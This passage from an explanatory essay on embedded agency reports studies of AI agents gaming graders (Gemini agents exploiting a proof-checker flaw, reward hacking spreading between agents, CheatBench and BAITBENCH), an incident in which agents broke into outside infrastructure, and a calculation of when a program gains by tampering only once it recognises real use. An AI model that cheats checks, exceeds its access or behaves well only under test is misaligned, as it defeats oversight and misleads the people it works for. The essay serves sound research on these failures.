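METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. METR found it reassuring that the cheating was open enough to detect, and said it might worry more about a later model that cheated much less, since that model might have learned to hide its cheating. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

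According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 472*, a 2026 Google DeepMind study had 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents work together to try to prove 71 mathematical statements, from simple problems to open conjectures. An automatic checker graded the proofs, and the agents had instructions not to try to bypass it. Successful proofs went into a library that every agent could read. After 57 minutes the agents had solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the checker, and within 27 minutes the other 34 problems also counted as solved.

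Only 14 of the agents used the flaw, 5 of them after hesitating. Another 24 refused and objected, and 62 never noticed it. Some of those that gave in had seen false proofs enter the library and concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff. Others had lost problems they were honestly working on, because a problem left the pool as soon as anyone "solved" it. The objectors couldn't remove false proofs, and nobody was monitoring the channel they used to send reports to the organisers. This was a case study of one model, so the percentages may not carry over to other groups of agents.

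Controlled experiments support the finding that cheating spreads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and told them not to cheat on it. Of the agents that saw only honest work by their teammates, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one (34%) still cheated.

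### Are these just badly specified tasks?

A sceptic can explain most of these observations without any theory of embedded agents. A buggy test rewards the wrong thing, a system trained to pass tests will find the bug, and the engineer should fix the test. On this view, the cheating models are more like Layzell's "oscillators" that amplified radio waves than like an agent inside a delusion box.

Perhaps many agents "cheat" because they have reasonably misunderstood what the user will accept. The effect of wording is good evidence for this view. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents that had seen no previous work did. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that changing one sentence sharply reduced cheating at chess. The original prompt asked the agent to beat the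 best chess algorithms, and the new one asked it to show its ability against other players.

But misunderstanding can't explain all of it. CheatBench gives agents difficult assignments in which the user clearly expects honest work, and leaves a clue to something like an answer key. An agent that notices the clue has cheated only if it goes on to read the key. Across ten kinds of task, nine agents had overall cheating rates ranging from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. The agents faced the same tasks, so the wording alone can't account for the difference. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next step.

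*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found an even smaller effect from instructions. Judges classed 57% of the final solutions as cheating, and a prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by 6 percentage points.

These results show that better instructions are not enough, but they don't show that we need the theory of reward tampering. We can distinguish the two explanations by asking what would happen with a perfect reward function. On the grid, the ordinary agent tampers even after the user has corrected the settings, so no improvement to the function would stop it. Vaid's agents would have had nothing to exploit if the faulty test had been correct. DeepMind's agents exploited a flaw in the checker, and a checker without that flaw would have rejected their proofs. In these two cases, the sceptic seems right.

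METR's evaluation is harder to classify. A hidden test may be an excellent measure of whether a program works, but it becomes uninformative once the model has found out what it contains. This isn't tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because the model hasn't changed the test or falsified its input. But it isn't just a mistake about what to reward either, because it happens when the test is stored somewhere the model can reach, a problem Alexei never has with his video game. Storing the test somewhere else is the usual remedy, and that is still ordinary engineering.

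That remedy works only if the barrier holds. In an incident that Phan and colleagues discuss, OpenAI agents being evaluated with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then broke into a separate company, Hugging Face. OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor. An engineer who relies on barriers has to anticipate every way an agent could reach the scoring process, much as Bird and Layzell would have had to anticipate every way the world could affect their circuits.

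Still, these models differ from Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, which plans to maximise a signal it will receive. Vaid's agents ran on released models with fixed weights, so nothing they did in the experiment could earn them further training reward. They may have learned in training to aim for passing scores, or just copied a method that worked. Schmidhuber's rule can't simply be applied to them either, because it specifies which reward function an agent should use when it evaluates a plan, and a model trained by reward may not contain a reward function.

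## Can an agent trust the successor it builds?

The delivery robot can tamper with its reward because something physical produces it. Its decision program is physical too. Suppose the company lets the robot write its own software updates. A good update would make the robot better at its job, but the robot has to judge the update with its current program.

If an agent could predict what a new program would do in every situation, it would already know how to do the same things, and the new program could hardly be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself. An agent therefore has to trust a smarter successor for general reasons, without foreseeing each action. Demski and Garrabrant observe that people do something similar when they plan a drive to a new city, choosing the route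 in advance but not every step.

Standard decision theory can't represent trusting a successor's choices without knowing what they will be, because a logically omniscient agent that knows its successor will choose rationally also knows what those choices will be. The same problem arises when an agent tries to keep its own goals the same over time. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between doing that and building a successor that shares its goals.

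### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with an ordinary learning program for dealing with the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, its environment, its rewards and how long each computation takes.

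The search program writes candidate rewrites and looks for a proof that

$$E[\text{future reward} \mid \text{rewrite now}] > E[\text{future reward} \mid \text{keep the present code}]$$

As soon as it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the search program as well.

The machine can accept the first rewrite that passes the test, even though a better one could turn up later. Keeping the present code includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side already counts later discoveries. Suppose the robot has 100 trips left. One rewrite would save a minute per trip but end the search, for a total of 100 minutes. If the robot keeps searching, it will find a rewrite after 10 trips that saves 3 minutes per trip, for a total of 270. The early rewrite fails the test. A version of it that kept the search going would save 280 minutes and pass. Schmidhuber concludes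 that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and the way it searches.

The machine has to ignore any change that it can't prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because he thinks humans can't do much either if no proof exists. His argument seems hasty, since engineers constantly install changes that they have tested but can't prove are improvements.

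The proofs are also only as reliable as the axioms. If a Gödel machine ran on a chip like Thompson's and took its hardware axioms from the wiring diagram, it could prove that it should switch off cells it needs.

The machine faces a further difficulty even if the axioms are true. To value its present code, it has to judge the rewrites that this code will make later. It knows that the code will make only rewrites it has proved useful, but it also needs to know that those rewrites will in fact be useful.

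### From "provable" to "true"

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this difficulty in a simpler agent. Suppose the robot's controller, A, makes a move only after proving in a formal system *T* that the move is safe. A has designed another controller, B, which follows the same rule and uses the same system but finds proofs faster. Installing B is also a move, so A needs a proof that it is safe. A can reason as follows:

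1. B's code shows that B makes a move only after finding a proof in *T* that the move is safe.
2. So if B makes move *b*, then *T* proves "*b* is safe".
3. If *T* proves "*b* is safe", then *b* is safe.
4. So every move that B makes is safe.

The problem is step 3. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this step only for moves that it can prove safe anyway. A would have to find those proofs itself, which is the work it wanted to leave to B. For any other move, A could try to show that B will never make it by showing that *T* doesn't prove it safe. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof in *T* that *T* fails to prove something would also prove *T* consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, *T* can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

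Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. It arises even when B is no smarter than A. A can't approve an exact copy of itself by this argument, or even leaving itself switched on until tomorrow.

### Weaker systems and postponed chores

A could get step 3 by reasoning in a stronger system than B does. Start with a system *T*₀ and define each later one by

$$T_{n+1} = T_n + \text{“whatever } T_n \text{ proves is true”}$$

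A controller that uses *T*₅ can approve a successor that uses *T*₄, because step 3 is now an axiom. That successor can approve one that uses *T*₃, and so on, until a controller uses *T*₀ and can't approve any further successor in this way. A robot that starts at *T*₅₂ and updates itself weekly will reach that point in a year. Each version can also prove less than the one before, even if its hardware is faster, so a later controller may be unable to prove that a move is safe when an earlier one could have.

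By Löb's theorem, a single system with the axiom "whatever this system proves is true" proves everything, including that every move is safe, so this simpler option doesn't work.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an opposite danger, the procrastination paradox, for agents that trust their later selves without good reason. Suppose the robot has to clean its camera at some point, with no deadline. Each evening it reasons that tomorrow's controller will either clean the camera or establish that a later one will. It trusts whatever tomorrow's controller establishes, so it concludes that the camera will get cleaned and leaves the job. Every later controller reasons the same way, so none of them ever cleans the camera. Each decision is consistent with the robot's beliefs, but its belief that the camera will get cleaned is false. A deadline would help, because the last controller couldn't pass the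 job on, but many goals don't have one.

### Trusting a later self in degrees

An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need certainty. Suppose B would save two minutes per trip, but A assigns a 0.1% probability to B making a mistake on any given trip, which would lose the equivalent of 1,000 minutes. Installing B then has an expected gain of 2 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 minute per trip, so A should do it. A proof-based agent can't make this trade. But A needs a way to estimate the 0.1%, and it can't just simulate everything B will do.

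Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that he didn't prove that probabilistic agents trust their successors. Soares and Fallenstein also warned that many of the obstacles reappear in early systems that combine logic with probability. These claims are compatible, because removing one proof that trust is impossible doesn't show how to achieve it.

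Logical inductors, the markets in mathematical statements, offer a more positive result. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an inductor comes to trust its own later prices. Roughly, for a statement φ and a probability *p*,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

If the inductor supposes that its later self will give φ a probability above 80%, it now gives φ a probability of at least about 80%. In the simplest case, the market is already sure that the later price of φ will be above 80 cents. If today's price were 60 cents, a trader could buy now and sell later at a profit, and a logical inductor doesn't let an efficient trader do this indefinitely.

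The inductor never has to prove that its later beliefs are true, so it avoids step 3. But like its other properties, this one holds only in the long run. It also applies only to the inductor's own later prices, not to a newly written program, and it doesn't ensure that a later version with accurate beliefs will still have the same goal.

### Successors that keep the decision rule

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would leave its successor's decision-making unchanged. They say one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to make any of a given set of modifications to the other. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to remove it from its later selves, so the property repeats over time like tiles.

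Causal decision theory doesn't tile, meaning that an agent using it won't always want its successor to use it too. A causal agent that expects Newcomb's predictor to study it would rewrite itself to take one box. An updateless agent has no such reason to rewrite itself.

It is easy to prove that an agent that picks its whole policy at once has no reason to rewrite itself, provided the world is "fair". Demski and colleagues use this word to mean that an agent's success depends on its behaviour and not on its code. Rewriting itself can then only give the agent the behaviour of some other policy, which it could have picked directly. But this agent doesn't need to trust its later selves, because a single calculation has already settled everything they will do. That calculation is also enormous, since with two actions and 100 possible observations the agent has to compare 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about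 10³⁰.

A more realistic updateless agent chooses only its response to the observation in front of it. It can then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button twice, knowing each time which press this is but not remembering its earlier choice. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press is green with probability *g*, the two buttons are worth

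$$\text{green: } 10g \qquad\quad \text{red: } 5(1-g)$$

and it presses red whenever *g* is below 1/3. Such an agent would have good reason to rewrite itself, so a theorem about trust has to rule out cases like this.

Demski and colleagues' main theorem does so and covers rewrites that force a single later action. Suppose the robot could solder a wire tonight that would make tomorrow's controller take the long way. The argument then runs as follows:

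1. By fairness, soldering the wire is worth the same as pretending to solder it in a world where tomorrow's controller takes the long way anyway.
2. That can't be worth more than the best combination of some ordinary action tonight and some action tomorrow.
3. The robot expects to do at least as well as this if tomorrow's controller picks its part of the best combination, even though the robot doesn't know what that part is.
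4. It believes that its usual rule, choosing one action at a time, would make the same choice tomorrow.
5. It knows that tomorrow's controller will follow that rule. So some ordinary action tonight is worth at least as much as soldering the wire.

The robot reaches this conclusion without predicting which way tomorrow's controller will go, as the Vingean principle requires. The weak point is step 3. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they admit that this nearly violates the principle. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, allows an error in this estimate and shows that the conclusion is then off by at most the same amount. If the estimate can be wrong by two minutes, the robot may prefer a rewrite by up to two minutes. This preference disappears only if the error shrinks to zero as the robot learns, for all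 the later choices that a rewrite could affect.

Demski and colleagues call their results sketches. They think the theorem could cover more kinds of rewrite, but probably not every permanent one, because an agent that learns from experience never sees all the consequences of a permanent change.

They would also like to combine the theorem with logical induction, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. An updateless agent that relied on them would be following nonsense. It needs to use what it has since worked out, except where something depends on what it would have done otherwise. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased and the agent watches some practice tosses. After heads, the predictor asks for $10. After tails, she pays $100 if the agent would have paid. If she considers only what the agent would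 do after those same practice tosses, and *h* is its resulting probability of heads, then paying is the better policy when

$$100(1-h) > 10h, \quad \text{so} \quad h < \tfrac{10}{11}$$

If she instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it did see and pay. Nobody has yet worked out how to draw this distinction when the evidence is a calculation instead of a coin toss.

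Even a perfect theorem of this kind would protect bad goals as well as good ones. An agent that trusts its successors may also resist engineers who want to change them. Demski and colleagues suggest avoiding this by having the agent trust humans in the same sense, so that it has no wish to interfere when someone tries to modify it or shut it down.

### Systems that test instead of proving

Current self-improving AI systems change themselves without first proving that the changes are improvements. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews systems that revise their own prompts, build skill libraries, adjust a model's weights or rewrite the code around the model. One of these, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites its own code and judges the changes by benchmark scores rather than by proof. Another, the Huxley Gödel Machine, estimates how well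 a version's descendants will perform, so it can keep a low-scoring version whose descendants look promising.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to these systems, because none of them needs to prove that whatever it proves is true. A high score is evidence that a new version is better, and a system can act on that evidence without being certain. A test can be useful even if it doesn't work every time, although Zhang and colleagues prove that no program can decide in every case whether a rewrite is an improvement.

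A system that has to test itself faces a similar problem. In the research that Zhang and colleagues review, models that criticised and revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often made their answers worse. The models had to find mistakes using the same abilities that had produced them. Much of this evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to how much newer models can improve this way. Unlike the Löbian obstacle, this problem has an obvious remedy, which is to get feedback from outside the model, such as by running the code or asking a person.

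A new controller can pass outside tests and still not be trustworthy. If it passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 decisions. A robot that makes 1,000 decisions a day could still fail almost daily. Faults can also build up over many updates. If each accepted update has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests missed, the chance that 100 updates contain none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

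These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that tests of a very capable system would. In their example, engineers might verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an AI general running a whole war could invent strategies nobody thought to test. They argue that where mistakes could be catastrophic, designers should also understand why a system will behave well, much as they use formal methods for autopilot software.

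A designer can combine the two approaches by proving a few narrow properties, such as a limit on the robot's speed, and testing the rest. Keeping the tests and the proof checker outside the part that the system may rewrite also helps, because the system then never has to approve replacements for them, and the regress stops. But the tests and checker don't improve along with the system, and it may eventually find a flaw in them, as DeepMind's agents did in their proof checker.

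## How do current language models behave towards copies, predictors and themselves?

A company that tests a new robot controller before installing it is trying to predict what the controller will do. If the company then installs it in all its robots, each robot works alongside copies of itself. Similarly, developers of language models routinely test a model on simulated tasks before release, then run many instances of it at once, which sometimes deal with one another on behalf of different users. Meulemans and colleagues add that systems developed separately can also end up alike, because they may arrive at similar solutions to the same task. Real software can therefore face situations that resemble Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, and researchers can test how it behaves in them.

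### Telling a model how similar the other player is

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. The prompt asked the model to maximise its own points and gave a score, from 0 to 100%, for how similarly the two players reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. The model was also told that the other player saw the same information. An earlier prompt described the model only as "X% similar to your opponent", which models interpreted in several incompatible ways.

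The researchers made up the scores and ran each model 10 times at each one. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. With a score, their behaviour varied:

| Model | Behaviour as the score rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Changes sharply from always defecting to always cooperating |
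| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Makes the same change more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also goes from always defecting to always cooperating |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates in 70% of runs at a score of 80%, but in none at higher scores |
| GPT-4o | Chooses largely at random, cooperating slightly more often as the score rises |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.

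Kundu and colleagues propose a simple rule to describe this behaviour. An agent that considers changing its strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability *b*, and will otherwise carry on as before. If both are defecting, the agent's expected points are

$$\text{keep defecting: } 1 \qquad\quad \text{switch to cooperating: } 2b + 0\,(1-b) = 2b$$

so switching pays when *b* is above ½. Starting from mutual cooperation gives the same threshold. When *b* is 0, the rule reduces to an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the players choose whatever is best for both if both do it.

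Changing the payoffs is a good test of the rule. Multiplying them all by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and the models behaved much as before. Making mutual cooperation worth 5 points and lone defection worth 6 lowers the threshold to 20%, and making them worth 10 and 11 lowers it to 10%. With these payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated nearly every time once the score reached a level somewhere between 10% and 30%. When the researchers set Gemini to reason at length, its switch to cooperation also became very sharp, as the rule predicts.

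Judging by their written reasoning, the models seem to have cooperated out of self-interest. Another model searched this reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own points was important throughout, while concern for the players' combined total was mostly absent. At high scores, up to 96% of the reasoning included the argument that similar players were likely to reach the same decision. But the fact that players reason identically can be used to argue for defecting. In one run at 100%, Claude reasoned that defecting was better whatever the other player did, that the other player would see this too, and that both would therefore defect.

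The rule fits less well with three players. In a public goods game, each player can contribute one point, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally among all three. A contributor gets back half a point from its own contribution and expects another *b* points from the other two, so contributing is again the better choice when *b* is above ½. Gemini contributed at high rates when *b* was 60% or more, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed.

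In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and crash if neither turns aside. Gemma usually turned aside, but it always went straight when the similarity score was 0%. Some models reasoned that a completely different player would make the opposite choice. A score of 0% could also mean that the players choose independently, in which case going straight is dangerous.

### Scores based on coin tosses

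Cooperating because of a high score makes sense only if the score is evidence about what the other player will do. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models took this into account by telling them where the score came from. The supposed sources included Newcomb-like problems, moral dilemmas and a survey of everyday interests. In two others, chosen to be uninformative, a separate process generated random die rolls or coin tosses for each player, and the score measured how well the two sequences matched.

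The source of the similarity score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when a high score came from random sequences. DeepSeek and Gemma generally ignored those scores, but when the score reached 100%, one of them still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%. The wording of the prompt often mattered more than the source of the score. When the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar, with the numbers reversed to match, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference.

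The researchers then measured real similarity between five of the models, using 150 questions from each of four tests. One method counted how often two models gave the same answer. The other showed a model its opponent's answers and reasoning and asked it to rate their similarity, without showing it its own answers. When the models played with these scores, they earned the following average points:

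| Source of the questions | Score from matching answers | Score from the model's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

Always defecting would earn 1 point and always cooperating 2. The models often gave different answers to the exam questions, so the matching scores were low and the models nearly always defected. When they rated the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and usually cooperated.

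A score is useful only if it shows how the other player's choice depends on the same reasoning as one's own, and even an accurate score may not show this. Two programs that always defect agree 100% of the time, but if one switched to cooperating, the other would still defect. Agreement on a personality test is also poor evidence of this dependence. GPT-5.4 mini's answers to the test matched those of each of the other four models at least 62% of the time, but it defected whatever the score, so a model that cooperated with it would earn nothing.

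### Knowing the theories and preferring one

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and four co-authors published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that separately tests what models understand and what they prefer. The current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model can reason about accurate predictors and copies. Random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no official answer.

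The 2024 research found that models that did better on the questions with correct answers, and on general tests of ability, were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal follow-up, reports that the major models of early 2026 take one box, smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and assign probability 1/3 to heads in the Sleeping Beauty problem. It also mentions a June 2025 test in which every model took one box. Functional decision theory recommends both taking one box and smoking, although an evidential agent that has already noticed its craving might do the same.

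By August 2026, the questions with correct answers had become too easy to distinguish the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. The best models still scored well below the estimated ceiling when judging arguments on subjects such as decision theory, philosophy and AI risk. So a model may know what each theory recommends and still judge the arguments for it poorly.

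Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, cited by Kundu and colleagues, again found that more capable models tend to prefer evidential answers. But when researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. The two findings are compatible, because evidential and functional agents make the same choices in Newcomb's problem and in problems with twins. A model may prefer these theories because it has worked through the arguments or because it has read a lot of text by people who prefer them, and a multiple-choice answer can't show which.

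### Training that favours defection

The 100-out-of-100 results come from an experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* on how training can change such preferences. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself. Each player got 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector gained 2 points and the other player lost 1.

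For each prompt, the researchers generated 16 answers and gave each a grade, which was its average score against the other 15. Training then made answers with above-average grades more likely and answers with below-average grades less likely. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect. The grades are

$$\text{cooperate: } \frac{11(1) + 4(-1)}{15} \approx 0.47 \qquad\quad \text{defect: } \frac{12(2) + 3(0)}{15} = 1.6$$

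The average is 0.75, so training encourages defection. It does so with any other mixture too, even though 16 cooperators would each get 1 and 16 defectors would each get 0. Bell and colleagues had earlier found a similar failure in agents that learn the value of each action, whereas this method adjusts the policy directly.

The training also changed Kimi's answers to abstract questions. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and 2 changed the other way. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, Kimi answered yes 0 out of 20 times before training and 18 out of 20 times afterwards. But its preference still depended on the wording. When asked whether LessWrong, a forum where functional decision theory is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in that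 dilemma, Kimi never answered yes, before or after training.

The researchers say they demonstrated that the effect is possible, in a setting they designed to make it easy to produce. They think developers are very unlikely to train released models on games this similar to the twin dilemma, and that later training might easily reverse the effect.

Training on something that seems unrelated can have a similar effect. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes training four open models to avoid large gambles. Agreement with evidential decision theory fell somewhat in all four, and agreement with causal decision theory rose in three. The researchers think causal reasoning suits a cautious agent. A cautious agent would take a sure $40 over a coin toss for $100. But if 10,000 copies each took a separate toss, their average winnings would almost certainly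 be between $48 and $52. A cautious agent that treats its choice as evidence about what all the copies choose, and cares about their total winnings, may therefore choose the toss.

### Can a model predict itself?

To reason about copies, an agent needs some idea of what it would do. The similarity ratings in Kundu and colleagues' experiment are a rough test of this, because the models rated their opponents without seeing their own answers. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which model it judged. On the exam, they were far higher than the share of matching answers. The models may have been rating the style of reasoning instead of the answers, but a rating of style would be little help in predicting a choice.

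*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reviews earlier studies which found that models have some ability to predict their own behaviour. One explanation is that a model has privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that an outsider lacks. Another is that the model making the prediction is the same as the model making the choice, so the two tend to give the same answer. When someone asks a model whether it would take one box in Newcomb's problem, it may answer as it would in the real choice without examining anything inside itself, and a copy of the model could predict that choice equally well.

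Comparing two models doesn't easily settle whether a model has privileged access to itself. Suppose model A predicts its own choices better than model B predicts them, even after B has learned from thousands of A's answers. A defender of privileged access would count this as evidence, but a sceptic could reply that A is bound to do better because no other model is as similar to A as A itself.

Lindsey avoids this difficulty by changing a model's internal activity and checking whether its reports change. In one experiment, he recorded the activity in Claude Opus 4.1 as it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. He then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model reported one that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before its own output could have given it a clue. With the best settings,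 Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and identified injected ideas about 20% of the time.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it didn't belong. When he asked about it, the model answered that the word was an accident. But when he also added a representation of bread to the model's earlier internal activity, it answered that the word was intentional. So the model seems to check a record of what it meant to write, and an experimenter can falsify that record, as an intruder could edit the delivery robot's log.

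These experiments are evidence of some privileged access, but of a very limited kind. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, and that they may make up the further details they give. Opus 4 and 4.1 are no longer among the strongest models. The experiments also didn't test whether a model can predict what it would do in a new situation, which is much harder than noticing an injected idea.

### When the predictor is a safety test

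A developer who tests a model before release is much like Newcomb's predictor. She runs the model in a simulated situation, predicts how it will behave in the real one, and decides whether to release it. A model that can't distinguish the two situations can't choose to behave well only in the test, but if it can tell them apart, the test may reveal little about what it will do after release.

Suppose a delivery program must pass 20 simulated trials. Installing it would be worth 100 points to the program if it always worked honestly, and 150 if it tampered with the scanner. It considers a policy of tampering whenever a situation seems real. Let *r* be the probability that it recognises a simulated trial, independently each time, and assume that it never mistakes a real situation for a trial. It passes only if it recognises all 20, so the policies are worth

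$$\text{always honest: } 100 \qquad\quad \text{tamper when it seems real: } 150\,r^{20}$$

Raising *r* from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the program's chance of passing from 12% to 82%, and the value of tampering from 18 points to 123. Tampering is the better policy when *r* is above about 0.98. So a program that often recognises tests may still have good reason to be honest, and adding trials strengthens that reason unless the same clue reveals all of them as tests.

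A causal agent can reason this way too, as in Neal's argument about simulations, because tampering in a trial would cause the company to reject the agent. A model can also behave differently in tests and in real use without any strategy, because the two look different.

Developers now measure whether models recognize tests. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card*, for example, lists "evaluation awareness" among the subjects of its alignment assessment. Kimi gave a clear example of such recognition early in its training on prisoner's dilemmas, when it wrote in its reasoning that many similar puzzles are "designed to elicit this cooperation when the opponent is a copy", and went on to cooperate. This suggests that some cooperation in these games may come from guessing what the experimenter wants. But it is a single example, and Kimi mentioned other reasons too, so it doesn't show how often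 models recognize tests or how much that affects their choices. Kundu and colleagues warn that publishing deceptive tests may make later ones less reliable, once models become familiar with them.

### From laboratory games to real use

A model's answers to questions show which theories it can apply and which one it endorses. Games provide better evidence about behaviour, because the model has to make a choice. But the points in these games can't be exchanged for anything, and the prompts state how similar the other player is, which real tasks rarely do. Kundu and colleagues also tested mostly smaller, cheaper models, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones.

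Records of models in real use could show whether copies act alike when money is at stake, but not why. Suppose two shops use the same model to set their prices, and both keep prices high. Each instance may have reasoned that its copy would do the same, or both may have responded to the same rise in costs. To find out, an experimenter could tell the instances in a random half of cases that the other shop uses a different model. If prices were lower in those cases, the models' beliefs about facing a copy would be part of the explanation. If not, shared costs or the models' ordinary pricing habits would be the more likely cause.

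## How much do these breakdowns matter for AI safety?

Knowing why two copies of a model set the same price would help a regulator, but most of the research on agents inside their own world began as an effort to make smarter-than-human systems safe. Soares and Fallenstein called the part of their agenda that covers most of the problems above "highly reliable agent designs". Researchers have long disagreed about how progress on these problems would make a real system safer, and sometimes about which claim was in dispute.

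Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, reviewed papers and forum discussions, consulted experts, and found four separate arguments. The most modest is that the research has some use. The other three are meant to show that it is the most important kind of safety research, because nobody will make very capable systems safe without it. Each of these depends on further beliefs:

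$$\text{top priority} = \text{AI is risky} \;\wedge\; \text{machine-learning methods won't suffice} \;\wedge\; (\text{clarity helps} \vee \text{an exact design helps} \vee \text{prediction is possible})$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Someone who expects safety methods designed for machine learning to be enough can therefore reject all three arguments without looking at any of the mathematics.

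### Useful without being essential

Wei Dai, who has worked on decision theory, made the modest argument that the subject could help people understand how a flawed decision procedure might cause an AI system to fail. Bell and colleagues' theorem is a good example, since it shows a designer, before training anything, that certain learners can't settle on the best policy in some versions of Newcomb's problem.

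The main objection is that the research might do more to make AI capable than to make it safe. Dai gave this as a reason for giving up his own work on decision theory. A possible reply comes from Cole Wyeth, who observes in the comments on his essay *We are confused about agency* (2026) that self-improving systems designed from theory tend to be less practical than the cruder methods of machine learning. If so, the theory is unlikely to speed up AI development, but it may be equally unlikely to make AI safer, except where it yields a warning that designers can use without building the idealised agent.

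Rice and Manheim found wide agreement that several approaches to safety are worth pursuing at once. As a made-up example, suppose machine-learning methods have a 60% chance of being enough, and research on foundations would succeed in 5% of the cases where they aren't. Adding that research would raise the overall chance of success from 60% to 62%. In a case like this, the modest argument can justify some funding even if the other three fail. But the same researchers might add more than two percentage points by working on something else.

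### Are we confused about agency?

Researchers at MIRI have more often argued that the field lacks a basic understanding of minds and agency, and that nobody can make advanced AI safe without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared this to planning a flight to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. On this view, the research might succeed without producing an exact theory, if it helps designers understand problems such as self-prediction well enough to notice when a system is getting them wrong.

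Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objects that a rough theory helps only with things one step away from it, and that each step from ideal agents to real systems is large. Suppose an insight about ideal agents has a 70% chance of holding for trained networks, then a 70% chance of holding for the particular system that matters, and then a 70% chance of leading to a remedy that works. The chance of all three is about 34%. Richard Ngo adds that machine learning research also reduces confusion, so work on ideal agents may not be the best way to reduce it.

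Some insights from the theory do apply to real systems. Ring and Orseau described their delusion box in 2011, and their worry is easy to recognise in a language model that rewrites its own reward function, although the model is very different from their agents. The theory helped people recognise the problem, but the usual remedies came from ordinary engineering.

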